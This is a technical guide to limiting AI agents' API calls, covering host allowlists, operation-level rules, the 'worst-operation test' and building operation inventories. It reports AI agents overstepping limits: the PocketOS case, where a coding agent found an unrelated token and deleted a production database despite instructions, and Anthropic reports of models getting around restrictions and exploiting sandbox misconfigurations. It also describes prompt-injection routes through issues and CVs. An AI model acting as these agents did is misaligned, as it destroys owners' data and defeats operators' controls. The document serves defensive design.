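# Controlling the API calls of AI agents: rules on the destination and rules on the operation

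## How an agent's API call travels and what can be checked on the way

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step. It reads a task, runs a command or calls a tool, reads the result and then chooses the next step. Agents do much of their work through web APIs. An API (application programming interface) is the part of an online service that other programs use, and a call to one is an HTTP request, the same kind of message that a browser sends to fetch a page. An agent can use APIs to file a bug report, search a customer database, or start or delete a server. For most of this it needs an API credential, a secret string that the service accepts as proof of who is calling.

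Whoever runs such an agent can limit where its requests go, usually with a destination allowlist, which lists the hosts (named machines such as api.github.com) that the agent may connect to and blocks all others. They can instead limit the operation, which is the action the server would perform for each request, such as reading, changing or deleting data, or running a command. Which limits are possible depends on how much of the request a checkpoint can read, and this changes along the way.

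### One request, from name to body

Suppose an agent has found a fault in a website's code and reports it on GitHub, the code-hosting service, where such a report goes by the name of an issue. From its shell the agent runs a small program that sends the following:

```
POST /repos/acme/website/issues HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer <token>
Content-Type: application/json

{"title": "Login page fails",
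 "body": "The page shows an error after sign-in.",
 "labels": ["bug"]}
```

The repository, acme/website, is invented; the format follows GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issues*.

Before sending the request, the program asks a DNS resolver, the internet's directory service, for the numerical address that matches the host name. Anyone on the path can read the name in an ordinary DNS query, and a defender who controls the resolver can block lookups of names that aren't on the list of allowed hosts. But some programs encrypt their lookups, and a program that already has the address doesn't make one, so a rule on lookups needs a second rule on the connection.

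The program then connects to the address, normally at port 443, the port for encrypted web traffic. Any firewall on the route can read the address and port and use them to allow or block the connection. However, the address does not reliably identify the service, because many hosts share one address and cloud services move between addresses. The practitioner guide *Egress Control for AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends writing rules on host names.

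The client then begins the handshake of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In its opening message, the ClientHello, the client normally names the host it wants in plain text, so a firewall can compare that name with an allowlist without decrypting anything. This check is becoming less dependable. In *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, Rescorla, Oku and colleagues (2026) specify a way to hide the name by encrypting the real ClientHello and placing it inside an outer one with innocuous values. An observer can then tell which provider the client is contacting but not which site, so a rule based only on the outer name cannot distinguish between the sites that provider hosts, even if there are thousands. Rescorla and colleagues point out that the name may still be revealed by an unencrypted DNS query or by the server's address.

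After the handshake, TLS encrypts everything in the block above. An observer on the network sees little more than how much data passes and when. The text is readable in the program that sends it, on the server that receives it, and at a proxy that performs TLS interception, which means decrypting the traffic with a certificate that the agent's sandbox (its closed-off working environment) trusts. All the finer rules depend on access to one of these places.

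The first line of the readable text is the request line, which contains the HTTP method, POST, and the path. According to GitHub's *Getting started with the REST API*, GET retrieves a resource, POST creates one, PATCH updates one, PUT replaces one and DELETE deletes one. GitHub follows this scheme "where possible", and other services may follow it less closely, so anyone writing a rule has to check each API's documentation. The scheme holds in this case, since POST on this path creates an issue and GET lists the existing ones. The path also names the target repository, acme/website.

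The headers come next, and they include the credential, a bearer token that the server accepts from anyone who presents it, including a thief. What the token can do depends on its scope, which is the set of resources and actions the provider allows it. To create an issue, GitHub requires a token with write permission for "Issues". The same permission also allows updating an issue, which includes closing it, as long as the user behind the token has the right to edit it. So a maintainer who gives an agent a token for filing bug reports also lets it close other people's issues. Token scope is a useful limit, and GitHub enforces it whatever route the request took, but GitHub defines the available permissions, and they may allow more than the task needs.

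The body comes last and here contains a title, a description and a label. In this request, the operation is clear before the body begins, but that is not always the case, even at GitHub. A request that corrects a typo in an issue and one that closes it both use PATCH on the same path, and they can be distinguished only by a field named `state` in the body. The body also carries free text written by the agent, which GitHub stores and shows to everyone who can read the repository.

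### Four checks on the same request

A *host-level rule* is based only on the destination (host name, address, port). A *method-and-path rule* also uses the HTTP method and the URL path. An *operation-level rule* identifies the requested action, whether the API specifies it in the method and path, a header or the body, and allows, denies or holds the request accordingly. *Content filtering* scans the data in a request or response for secrets, personal data or injected instructions, regardless of the operation.

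All four can let the bug report through. They differ in what else gets through with it.

| Check | A rule that admits the report | What the same rule also admits |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Allow api.github.com, port 443 | Every call to that host that the token permits, including DELETE on /repos/acme/website, which deletes the repository |
| Method and path | Allow POST on /repos/acme/website/issues | An issue containing any text at all, such as a customer's address |
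| Operation | Allow "create an issue" in acme/website | The same issue with any text, through whichever of GitHub's APIs it arrives |
| Content | Allow any request in which the scan finds no secret | The deletion of the repository, since that request contains nothing suspicious to find |

The method-and-path rule and the operation-level rule give the same result on this request because the method and path identify the operation. The results differ for APIs that receive every request at one URL. Agents often call two APIs of this kind.

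GraphQL is a query language for APIs. A client typically sends every request to a single address such as /graphql, and the body defines the action, as the gateway vendor API7 explains in *What Are the Three Types of Operations in GraphQL?*. A *query* reads data, a *mutation* changes it and a *subscription* requests continuing updates. Within the operation, a root field names the action the server runs. To file the bug report this way, the agent would send a mutation with the root field `createIssue`. A mutation that deleted something would have the same host, method and path, so a policy must check the body to tell them apart. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, the manual for the rules of its agent sandbox OpenShell, describes a "read-only" preset that permits the methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS on an ordinary HTTP API, but permits operations of type query on a GraphQL API, whatever the method.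 A sample rule in the manual admits mutations only if their root field is `createIssue`. The language these rules depend on changes slowly. The September 2025 edition of its specification, which Byron (2025) presented in *Announcing the September 2025 Edition of the GraphQL Specification*, was the first in four years.

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems, in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A server declares a set of tools, and the agent calls them by name. According to *Streamable HTTP*, the part of the MCP specification that covers web traffic, every call is a POST to one address, with the tool's name in the body. Since the version of July 2026, the client must repeat that name in a header, `Mcp-Name`, so that a gateway can "route and authorize on headers directly" (Model Context Protocol,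 2026, release post). The header identifies the tool but may not show the operation. For example, one tool in the specification, `execute_sql`, runs whatever database command the agent supplies, so the header is the same whether the command reads a table or empties it. The server may also send requests of its own. An MCP server that wraps GitHub's API makes its own connection to GitHub, and a checkpoint that monitors only the agent's process misses that request.

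### How agents differ from ordinary programs

Companies have let programs call APIs for decades without reading every request. An ordinary program makes the calls that its developers wrote into it, so a reviewer can find them in the source code and list them. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes applications in which a language model interprets the user's request, determines the next action, constructs the parameters and invokes the tools. These calls are created only when the agent runs, so a reviewer cannot list them beforehand. If the agent has a shell, it can also write a new program that makes the call, and a restriction built into one of the agent's tools does not apply to that program.

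The text that an agent reads can also steer it. This weakness, called prompt injection, arises when developers put their own instructions and untrusted content into a single prompt and rely on the model to keep them apart. In the *indirect* form, an attacker without access to the system writes something that the system will later process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV with a hidden line that tells a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. An attacker can do the same with GitHub issues, because an agent that sorts incoming bug reports reads them all. Creating an issue requires only read access to the repository, which practically anyone has if the repository is public.

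That title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent the older attack completely, because a database has separate channels for commands and data. A language model has no such separation and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, so David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. This conclusion rests on how the models work, and a future design could overturn it. The advice drawn from it is to assume that an attacker who controls the text can use any tool or API the agent can use, and to constrain the agent's actions with safeguards that are not themselves language models. That advice does not depend on prompt injection remaining unpreventable forever.

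Even without an attacker, an agent may pursue its task in a way that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and others in which it got around restrictions on what it could fetch or read. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but the cases matter for policy design because they show that an agent can treat a restriction as an obstacle to the task. A filter that searches incoming text for malicious instructions cannot prevent this when the text contains none. A rule on the outgoing request applies with or without an attacker, because it does not depend on why the agent sent the request.

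### Three kinds of harm

What can go wrong falls under three headings, and they call for different checks.

An agent can do harm by destroying or changing something. In April 2026, a coding agent wiped the database of the company PocketOS. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that this took nine seconds. This kind of harm comes from the operation. The destination is usually a service the agent needs for its work, and the request may contain no suspicious words, so neither an allowlist nor a content filter can be relied on to block it.

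A destination allowlist stops an agent from sending data to a stranger's server. *Egress Control for AI Agents* warns of a less obvious leak, through a free-text field of a permitted service, such as a support ticket, a chat message, or a comment on an issue. Because the operation is permitted too, only a check on the content can distinguish a harmless bug report from one that contains a password. Banning write operations would still leave a way to leak data, because a read request also contains text that the agent composed.

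The remaining harm is reaching a system that should be out of reach, such as an internal database, a production server accessed from a test environment, or a stranger's website. Because the contact itself is the problem, whatever the operation, the natural defence is a list of permitted hosts, but this works only if the agent's traffic is checked against it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a review of recent internal evaluations found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none of these led to the compromise of an outside system.

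## Judging whether a list of permitted hosts is enough

A defender can enforce a destination allowlist by filtering on IP addresses, by resolving host names to IP addresses and filtering on those, or by sending all traffic through a proxy that checks which host the client requests. The same list can admit different traffic depending on the method.

### How host-level rules work

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across a cluster of machines, has address rules built in. An agent on Kubernetes runs in a pod (a container or a small group of containers), and by default a pod can connect to anything. Once an administrator applies an egress policy (a policy for outgoing traffic) to the pod, the pod can make only the connections the policy lists, according to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*. Each entry gives a range of addresses and, optionally, a port. If several policies apply,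 the pod can make any connection that at least one of them allows. It's easy to overlook that a policy that blocks everything also blocks DNS, so the agent can't look up any name, and that a policy has no effect unless the cluster's network plugin enforces it. As of version 1.36, these policies can't target a service by name or log the connections they block.

Address rules work well for internal servers whose addresses rarely change, but poorly for public services. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)*, a guide to an agent that manages cloud infrastructure, warns that GitHub and the package registries PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript) use large address ranges that change often, and that an outdated list breaks the agent. An address also reveals very little about a request. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which describes a system for checking coding agents' actions,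 notes that installing a package and sending data to an attacker's server both appear as a connection to some address on port 443.

Cilium, a network plugin for Kubernetes, lets the administrator write a host name instead of an address. It intercepts the answers to the pod's DNS lookups and adds the addresses in them to an address rule. In an example from Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies*, a pod with permission for api.github.com gets a reply from that host, while its connection to support.github.com times out. The final check is still on the address, so these rules can't separate two sites at the same address. According to Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies*, they share all the limitations of address rules.

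Cloud providers sell filtering by hostname for the clusters they manage, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) lists its limits. Microsoft's version is a paid add-on that may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod, a rate few agents will reach. Google's accepts at most 50 addresses for each name, and a large public service could have more.

A proxy can check the host name itself. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code does this in its optional sandbox for shell commands. The commands can reach the network only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which compares the requested host name with the allowlist. By default it doesn't decrypt the traffic. After a name passes, the proxy looks up the address and refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, such as 169.254.169.254, where a cloud machine can fetch its own configuration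 and often its credentials. Programs that ignore the proxy settings, including most database drivers, can't connect even to a permitted host. Anthropic also warns that, because the proxy relies on the name the client supplies, code in the sandbox may be able to reach a host that isn't on the list. For stronger guarantees, Anthropic recommends a proxy that decrypts the traffic.

Whoever writes the list has to know what each entry matches, because products differ. In GitHub's firewall for its Copilot agent, an entry for a domain also admits all its subdomains. In the test environment of *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents under strict security settings, a plain name matches only that host, and a name that starts with `*.` matches subdomains at any depth. In Cilium, `*.` matches only one level of subdomains. In Claude Code's sandbox, an entry without a port opens every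 port on the host. A list copied from one product to another can therefore admit more than its author intended, or block hosts the agent needs.

### What host-level rules do well

The main strength of a destination allowlist is that it blocks traffic to servers nobody has thought about. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, gives the example of a GitHub issue with hidden instructions that make the agent send its latest commit message to an outside server. If that server isn't on the list, the request fails even if nobody recognised the instructions as malicious. Denying by default also protects internal databases and production servers, as long as they aren't listed.

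Host rules also take little work, because the defender doesn't have to decrypt anything, install certificates in the sandbox or study how each API names its operations. Finding the right hosts "might take some trial and error", as OpenAI puts it, but mistakes usually show up quickly because the agent's task fails. When Copilot's firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request (the proposed code change) showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

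A short list is easy to audit, too. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) describes a policy for an agent that looks up vendors and checks payment records. The policy allows two hosts, one for the finance API and one for the vendor API, and denies all others. Imam advises using exact names so that a reviewer can see which hosts are allowed without interpreting a wildcard. The defender first runs the policy in audit mode, which logs the calls it would refuse but lets them through, then enforces it and tests one permitted call and one forbidden call. Microsoft's egress control was a preview feature in September 2026 and not intended for production, but the procedure works with any product that can log refusals.

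A list of permitted hosts restricts only the traffic that is checked against it. Copilot's firewall covers programs that the agent starts from its shell but not MCP servers, and Claude Code's sandbox has the same gap. Even if all traffic is checked, the list controls only where requests go. What an agent can do at the destination depends mainly on its credentials, so Microsoft's guide calls permissions the primary security boundary and network control a complement to them.

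### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS, the company whose database a coding agent wiped, makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it deleted the data on 24 April 2026.

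The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day. As told by Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk at Railway. It searched for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a request that amounts to this:

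```
POST /graphql/v2 HTTP/1.1
Host: backboard.railway.app
Authorization: Bearer <token>

{"query": "mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: \"<id>\") }"}
```

The volume held the production database. Only the body distinguishes this request from a harmless one. A call that only lists the account's projects would also be a POST to `/graphql/v2` on backboard.railway.app, and it could carry the same token. The deletion appears only in the root field, `volumeDelete`, so an operation-level rule would have to check that field.

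An allowlist that omitted Railway's API host would have blocked the request, and neither Crane nor Railway mentions PocketOS having one. Such a list would have been enough if the agent had no need to contact Railway. But many agents deploy software or read server logs, so they need the provider's API on the list. A host rule then allows the deletion too, and so does a method-and-path rule.

Crane blames Railway more than the agent. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, and Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete production volumes. The API also required no confirmation, such as typing the volume's name. The backups were in the same volume, and the most recent other copy that PocketOS could find was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy and spent the weekend reconstructing customers' bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

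The agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action, but the incident shows that the instructions did not prevent the deletion.

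Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's about the request. Railway's server ran the mutation because the request carried a valid token, just as it would have for a deployment script. The token had account scope, the widest Railway offers. Crane had written that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Most of these narrower tokens limit which projects a caller can reach, so they don't fully answer Crane's complaint that a token for managing domains could delete a disk.

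The two accounts differ most on whether the data was gone. On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered it, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site backups for disasters, even for customers who set up none. But a customer couldn't have counted on this at the time. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another user asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

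Railway has since changed the API so that deletions made through it are *soft deletes*, which can be undone for 48 hours, as deletions in the web dashboard already could. Abdelwahab concludes that the problem can't recur. That seems right for an accidental deletion noticed within two days. But the change doesn't cover other harmful mutations, such as a change to a production setting, and a defender can't assume that other providers offer the same delay.

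### The worst-operation test

A defender can judge a destination allowlist by identifying, for each permitted host, the worst operation that any credential within the agent's reach allows there. If that operation would be tolerable, a host-level rule is enough for that host. Otherwise, the defender has to remove the host, remove or narrow the credential, or add a rule that restricts the operation.

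Credentials "within the agent's reach" include any it can find, as PocketOS's agent found a token that the company had never given it. The defender should therefore search every file the agent can read, its environment variables and any saved logins, and should also count credentials that a proxy or tool adds to the agent's requests. By default, shell commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the entire computer, including credential files, and the sandbox blocks only the credentials that the user lists. Anthropic's documentation gives the AWS credentials file and the variables `GITHUB_TOKEN` and `NPM_TOKEN` as examples of what to protect.

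The test depends on what the provider lets a credential do, regardless of why its owner created it. If the defender can't find this out, the safe assumption is that the credential can do anything its owner can. The test should also cover requests without a credential, since some services accept them.

Most coding agents need a **package registry** to install libraries, and OpenAI's preset list for Codex includes npmjs.org and pypi.org. Without a credential, the worst an agent can usually do is download a malicious package, whose code then runs in the sandbox. With a token that permits publishing, the agent could release a faulty or malicious version of the company's own package to everyone who installs it. The simplest remedy is to remove the token, since downloading public packages doesn't require one. If the registry accepts uploads at a separate host, leaving that host off the list also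 works.

Sometimes even a download is unacceptable. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model, describes sandboxes in which agents solve programming tasks. A registry there can be a route to the fix that the agent is supposed to write, so the report concludes that a policy must be written for the task as well as the host. For machine-learning tasks, the policy allowed PyPI and model downloads but denied datasets from the same model-sharing site. Storage can also be a problem. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) mentions reports that agents used a package mirror to leave data for later runs.

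An agent that only reads public code from a code host such as github.com needs no credential, and the worst it can do is leak data in its requests. An agent that fixes bugs usually has a token that can write. With that token, pushing a change to the branch from which the company automatically deploys could do more damage than deleting a repository, because the change would reach customers before anyone reviewed it, while developers often have copies of the deleted code on their own machines. A rule that checks only the host can't distinguish this push from one that puts a bug fix on a separate branch for review. A list of permitted hosts is therefore not enough for this agent unless its token can't change the deployment branch or the code host itself requires a review.

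For a chat service, the harm depends on who receives the message. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that an agent can contact benign and malicious accounts through the same messaging server, and suggests restricting which accounts it may contact. If the agent's token can post only in one internal channel, the worst it can do is send colleagues an embarrassing or misleading message, which many companies could accept. If the agent can write to customers or anyone else outside the company, it could send them confidential information or make promises in the company's name. Deleting the message later doesn't undo this, since people may have read it.

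**A cloud provider.** This host is the most likely to fail the test. The 205-domain allowlist in *Permission Denied*, adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web, includes `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.api.aws`. These two entries cover a very large part of Amazon's cloud, from storage to databases. With an administrator's key, an agent could delete databases along with their backups, create new keys or start thousands of machines at the company's expense. Even without a key, it could send data to other customers' storage under the same domain. OpenAI's preset list includes azure.com, which may carry similar risks. Such lists exist to make software downloads work, so anyone who adopts one should apply the test to every entry that covers more than downloads.

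### When a host-level rule suffices

A list of permitted hosts is enough for some agents. The clearest case is an agent with no confidential data to leak and no credentials to misuse, such as one that tests an open-source library and can contact only the registry that holds the library's dependencies. If it had confidential data, it would also need a check on the content it sends.

A service that is read-only for every caller also passes, such as a public documentation site without accounts or comments. The defender needs to confirm that the service itself is read-only, because an agent that has only ever read from it may still have a credential that can write to it.

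A list of permitted hosts can also be enough when it contains only one narrow internal API and every operation that API offers is acceptable. Whether this is true for Imam's invoice agent depends on its finance API. If the API only returns payment records, permitting the host is enough. If it also sends payments and the agent's credential allows that, the defender needs another rule, however short the list is.

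Podala Narasimha describes a Kubernetes design that deliberately makes host rules enough for the agent's pod by having a gateway check operations. The pod can contact only DNS, the internal gateway and one model endpoint, the host that runs the language model. That endpoint is on Amazon's cloud, but the policy names the exact host, bedrock-runtime.us-west-2.amazonaws.com, and the agent's cloud role allows it only to call the model. The agent can't contact the Kubernetes control server, so to change anything on the cluster it has to ask the gateway, which checks each tool call and its arguments before passing it to a server that holds the necessary credentials. Data can still get out one way, in the text the agent must send to the model provider. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the design withstands attacks, so the argument for it rests on its structure.

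### The case for starting with host rules

Starting with an allowlist may give a team a false sense of security. The team may see a short list and a log full of refusals and conclude that the agent is under control, while a forgotten token leaves the production database exposed. The PocketOS case makes this a serious concern, and it is a reason to apply the worst-operation test to the list. Skipping the list would leave the same token usable at the same host and let the agent reach every other host as well.

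Checks on the operation also depend on host rules, because an agent that can connect directly to the internet can bypass the proxy that does the checking. *AgentBouncer* therefore uses an ordinary host rule to block every connection except those to the proxy and those that stay on the agent's own machine. It then examines the method, URL and body of each request at the proxy.

Starting with hosts also reduces the later work of writing rules for operations. These rules take time to write because someone has to read each API's documentation to find which part of a request specifies the action. With a default deny in place, a team needs them only for the permitted hosts that fail the worst-operation test. For many agents, these will be a few services, such as the code host and the cloud provider.

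## Listing the operations an agent needs and finding where each API names them

For each host that fails the worst-operation test, the defender needs to list the operations the agent's task requires, what each one does, and which part of a request identifies it. Without this list, a default-deny policy will probably break the agent, and a looser policy will allow operations nobody has thought about.

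### Recording the agent's traffic

To list the operations an agent needs, the defender runs it on its usual tasks and records every request without blocking any. The recorder must be able to read the requests, because a log of connections shows only hosts. In OpenShell, the administrator can set `enforcement` to `audit` for a host whose traffic the proxy inspects, according to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*. agentsh, a tool that restricts an agent's files, commands and network traffic, also accepts the decision `audit` in its API rules, but its manual, *Policy Reference*, says the decision has no effect yet. It's worth checking that a test request appears in the log before relying on it.

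A useful log entry contains the host, the method, the path, any operation name in a header or the body, the label of the credential used (never the secret itself) and the server's response code. Replacing the variable parts of each path with placeholders makes the log much shorter. Requests for issues 41, 42 and 43 then become a single line, `GET /repos/{owner}/{repo}/issues/{issue_number}`, the same form GitHub's documentation uses.

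During the recording, only the destination allowlist and the token's scope limit the agent, so the runs should use a test account or a copy of the data. The log may also include operations the task didn't require. If PocketOS had been recording on the day its agent deleted the database, `volumeDelete` would have appeared in the log like any other call. Someone therefore has to find a reason for each logged operation before permitting it.

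### Reading the published description

The log can't show what else the agent could have done, so the defender also needs the API's own list of operations. Many REST APIs publish one as an OpenAPI file, a machine-readable description of every path, method and parameter. GitHub's *About the OpenAPI description for the REST API* notes that each GitHub product has its own version, so a company that runs its own GitHub server needs a different file from one that uses api.github.com. For a GraphQL API, the equivalent is the schema, which lists the root fields under the `Query` and `Mutation` types. An MCP server returns its list of tools on request.

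These lists can be long. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) counted 23,284 operations across the 319 services of one major cloud provider, an average of 73 per service, with 921 in the largest. Nobody will classify all of those by hand, but the defender can leave out every operation that the agent's token doesn't allow. GitHub states which permission an operation needs and lists the method and path pairs that the tokens of installed apps can use.

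Published API descriptions contain mistakes. *Making REST APIs Agent-Ready* (2025) tested a program that turns OpenAPI files into MCP servers, using 50 real APIs with 5,066 endpoints. Of 1,023 sampled calls, 76.5% worked at first, and the researchers traced the failures to inconsistencies and omissions in the files. Corrections averaging 19 lines per API raised the figure to 99.9%. The study didn't measure how many operations a typical file leaves out, but the errors it found are a good reason to compare the description with the log and investigate any request the description doesn't cover.

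An internal API may have no description at all. *OOPS* (2026) presents a method for generating one from the API's source code with a language model, at an average cost of $0.41 per API. The generated description needs the same comparison with real traffic.

### Sorting operations by effect and reversibility

Six classes cover most of what an API can do:

- **Read:** return data.
- **Create:** add something new, such as an issue or a comment.
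- **Change:** alter something that exists.
- **Delete:** remove it.
- **Administer:** alter who may do what, or how the service protects itself. Adding a collaborator, issuing a token and switching off a review requirement belong here.
- **Pay:** move money or commit the company to spending it, for example by starting a rented server.

An operation that fits two classes goes in the one with the worse consequences. For example, issuing a token creates something, but it counts as administration because the token may keep working long after the task has ended.

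The HTTP method doesn't reliably indicate an operation's class. Starting a payment and issuing a refund are both POST requests in agentsh's sample policy for the payment service Stripe, but the policy permits one and denies the other. The sample policy for the chat service Slack allows a call that only lists channels to use either GET or POST.

The defender also needs to mark whether the company can undo each operation. API descriptions rarely include this, so the defender has to look in the provider's documentation or try the operation on test data. Locking an issue on GitHub is easy to undo, because the API has a matching unlock operation. Deleting a volume at Railway can now be undone, but only for 48 hours. A comment can be deleted, but people who follow the issue may already have received it by email, so it's safer to mark commenting as irreversible.

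Some reads are irreversible too. Once a password is in the agent's context, the company can replace it but can't undo the disclosure. Claw Patrol's *Rules*, the manual for a gateway that checks agents' requests, includes a sample Kubernetes policy that permits ordinary reads but denies any request for Secrets, the objects that store a cluster's passwords and keys.

### Where the name of the operation appears

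The last thing to record for each operation is where a checkpoint would find its name. This depends mainly on the style of the API.

| API style | Where the operation appears | Example |
|---|---|---|
| REST | Method and path | `DELETE /repos/acme/website/labels/bug` |
| GraphQL | Root field in the body | `closeIssue` |
| JSON-RPC | `method` field in the body | `"method": "deleteUser"` |
| MCP | `method` and tool name in the body, with copies in headers since July 2026 | `tools/call`, `execute_sql` |
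| gRPC | Path, as service and method | `/shop.Orders/CancelOrder` |
| Many AWS services | `Action` parameter or `X-Amz-Target` header | `Action=TerminateInstances` |
| Kubernetes | Verb (derived from the HTTP method) and resource in the path | `DELETE /api/v1/namespaces/test/pods/web-1` |
| SQL | The statement: its verb, tables and functions | `DELETE FROM bookings WHERE id = 17` |
| WebSocket | Messages sent after the connection opens | Set by each service |

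JSON-RPC is a simple format for calling a named function on a server, and MCP is built on it. gRPC also calls functions remotely and is common between a company's internal services. Its binary body is unreadable without the service's definition files, but the path is enough to identify the operation.

The same action can look quite different in each style. These three requests each add a label to an issue, first through GitHub's REST API, then through its GraphQL API, and then through an invented MCP server. They omit credentials and some required fields.

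```
POST /repos/acme/website/issues/42/labels HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com

{"labels": ["bug"]}
```

```
POST /graphql HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com

{"query": "mutation { addLabelsToLabelable(input:
  {labelableId: \"<id>\", labelIds: [\"<id>\"]})
  { clientMutationId } }"}
```

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.example.com
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: add_label

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
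 "params": {"name": "add_label",
            "arguments": {"issue": 42, "label": "bug"}}}
```

A request to DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, has an uninformative method and path, but a header identifies the operation:

```
POST / HTTP/1.1
Host: dynamodb.us-west-2.amazonaws.com
X-Amz-Target: DynamoDB_20120810.DeleteTable

{"TableName": "bookings"}
```

For MCP, the inventory should take the operation's name from the request body, because the server acts on the body. A server that follows the July 2026 version must reject a request whose headers don't match its body. Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Standardization*, the proposal that introduced the headers, advises gateways that use the headers to enforce policy to check that the request uses a protocol version that has this requirement.

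The log also has to include the tool's arguments, not only for database tools like `execute_sql`. *github-mcp 0.8.0*, a third-party server for GitHub's REST API, has only three tools (`search`, `get` and `call`), and an agent can use `call` to run any operation in the API.

Some connections reveal no operations to the checkpoint. A WebSocket connection begins as an HTTP request and then becomes a two-way stream of messages in a format the service chooses. agentsh's API rules don't cover WebSocket connections. Claw Patrol forwards SSH sessions, which run commands on a remote machine, without reading them, and logs a single event when a session starts. The defender has to list such a connection as a single entry in the inventory and judge it by the worst-operation test.

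### A worked example: triaging issues on GitHub

GitHub's OpenAPI description covered more than 600 operations when it was first published (GitHub, 2020). The 2026 version has 1,206, according to the documentation of *github-mcp*, a server generated from that description.

GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) describes an agent that needs few operations. When someone opens an issue, the agent reads it, looks through the code and other issues, posts a comment and adds labels. Its configuration permits two kinds of write, adding a comment and adding any of seven named labels. An agent could do this job directly through the REST API with eight operations. All the paths below except the search path begin with `/repos/{owner}/{repo}`.

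| Operation | Method and path | Effect | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get an issue | `GET /issues/{issue_number}` | Read | Nothing to undo if the repository is public |
| List issues | `GET /issues` | Read | Same |
| List an issue's comments | `GET /issues/{issue_number}/comments` | Read | Same |
| List the available labels | `GET /labels` | Read | Same |
| Read a file | `GET /contents/{path}` | Read | Same |
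| Search issues | `GET /search/issues` | Read | Same, if the token can see only public repositories |
| Add labels to an issue | `POST /issues/{issue_number}/labels` | Change | Yes, unless the label triggers an automated job |
| Comment on an issue | `POST /issues/{issue_number}/comments` | Create | No, because of the emails |

That is less than 1% of the API. The exact number depends on how the agent works. An agent with a local copy of the code, for instance, wouldn't need to read files through the API.

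Permitting every operation in the issues category would be a much looser rule. Pkg Stats' *github-rest-mcp*, a page about another server built from GitHub's description, lists 55 operations in that category, out of an earlier total of 1,112. Six of the agent's eight operations are among them, so the looser rule would also permit 49 that the agent doesn't need. One of those deletes a label from the repository and from every issue that has it.

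A triage agent with a broader role might also close issues, set their type and assign people to them. GitHub (2026) includes all three actions in its automation controls. Each can go through the same PATCH request as a typo correction, so the inventory needs a separate line for each change the agent may make, with the request body field that identifies it.

### What the inventory misses

A recording can easily miss rare operations, such as those the agent uses only after an error or at the end of the month. If the agent needs an operation in one run out of 50, and the runs are independent, the chance that 50 recorded runs all miss it is 0.98^50, or about 36%. It takes roughly 150 runs to bring this below 5%. Running the agent on deliberately awkward cases, such as an expired token or a deleted issue, will usually find these operations sooner. Reading the code of the agent's tools also helps,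 although it won't reveal the calls that the agent writes for itself in a shell.

The published description has gaps too. The notes to GitHub's *rest api description* say that many operations are available through several paths and that the file gives only the most common one. A host may also offer a second API that the file doesn't cover. None of the nine issue operations in GitHub's REST reference deletes an issue, but the GraphQL API at the same host has a `deleteIssue` mutation.

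The list of operations also changes over time. GitHub adds new endpoints to every supported version of its REST API, according to *REST API version 2026-03-10 is now available* (GitHub, 2026), so staying on an old version doesn't keep the list fixed. All these gaps matter most to a defender who permits everything except a list of dangerous operations. Under default deny, the checkpoint refuses an unlisted operation unless a permitted pattern is broad enough to match it.

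**Batch endpoints** accept several operations in one request. Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft 365, accepts up to 20 requests in a single POST to `/$batch`. A GraphQL mutation can contain several root fields, and plain JSON-RPC allows a list of calls in one body, though MCP now requires a separate POST for each message. If the log records only the path or the first operation name, the inventory will be missing operations. The recorder should list every operation in a batch. If it can't, the defender should leave the batch endpoint off the permitted list and have the agent send its requests one at a time.

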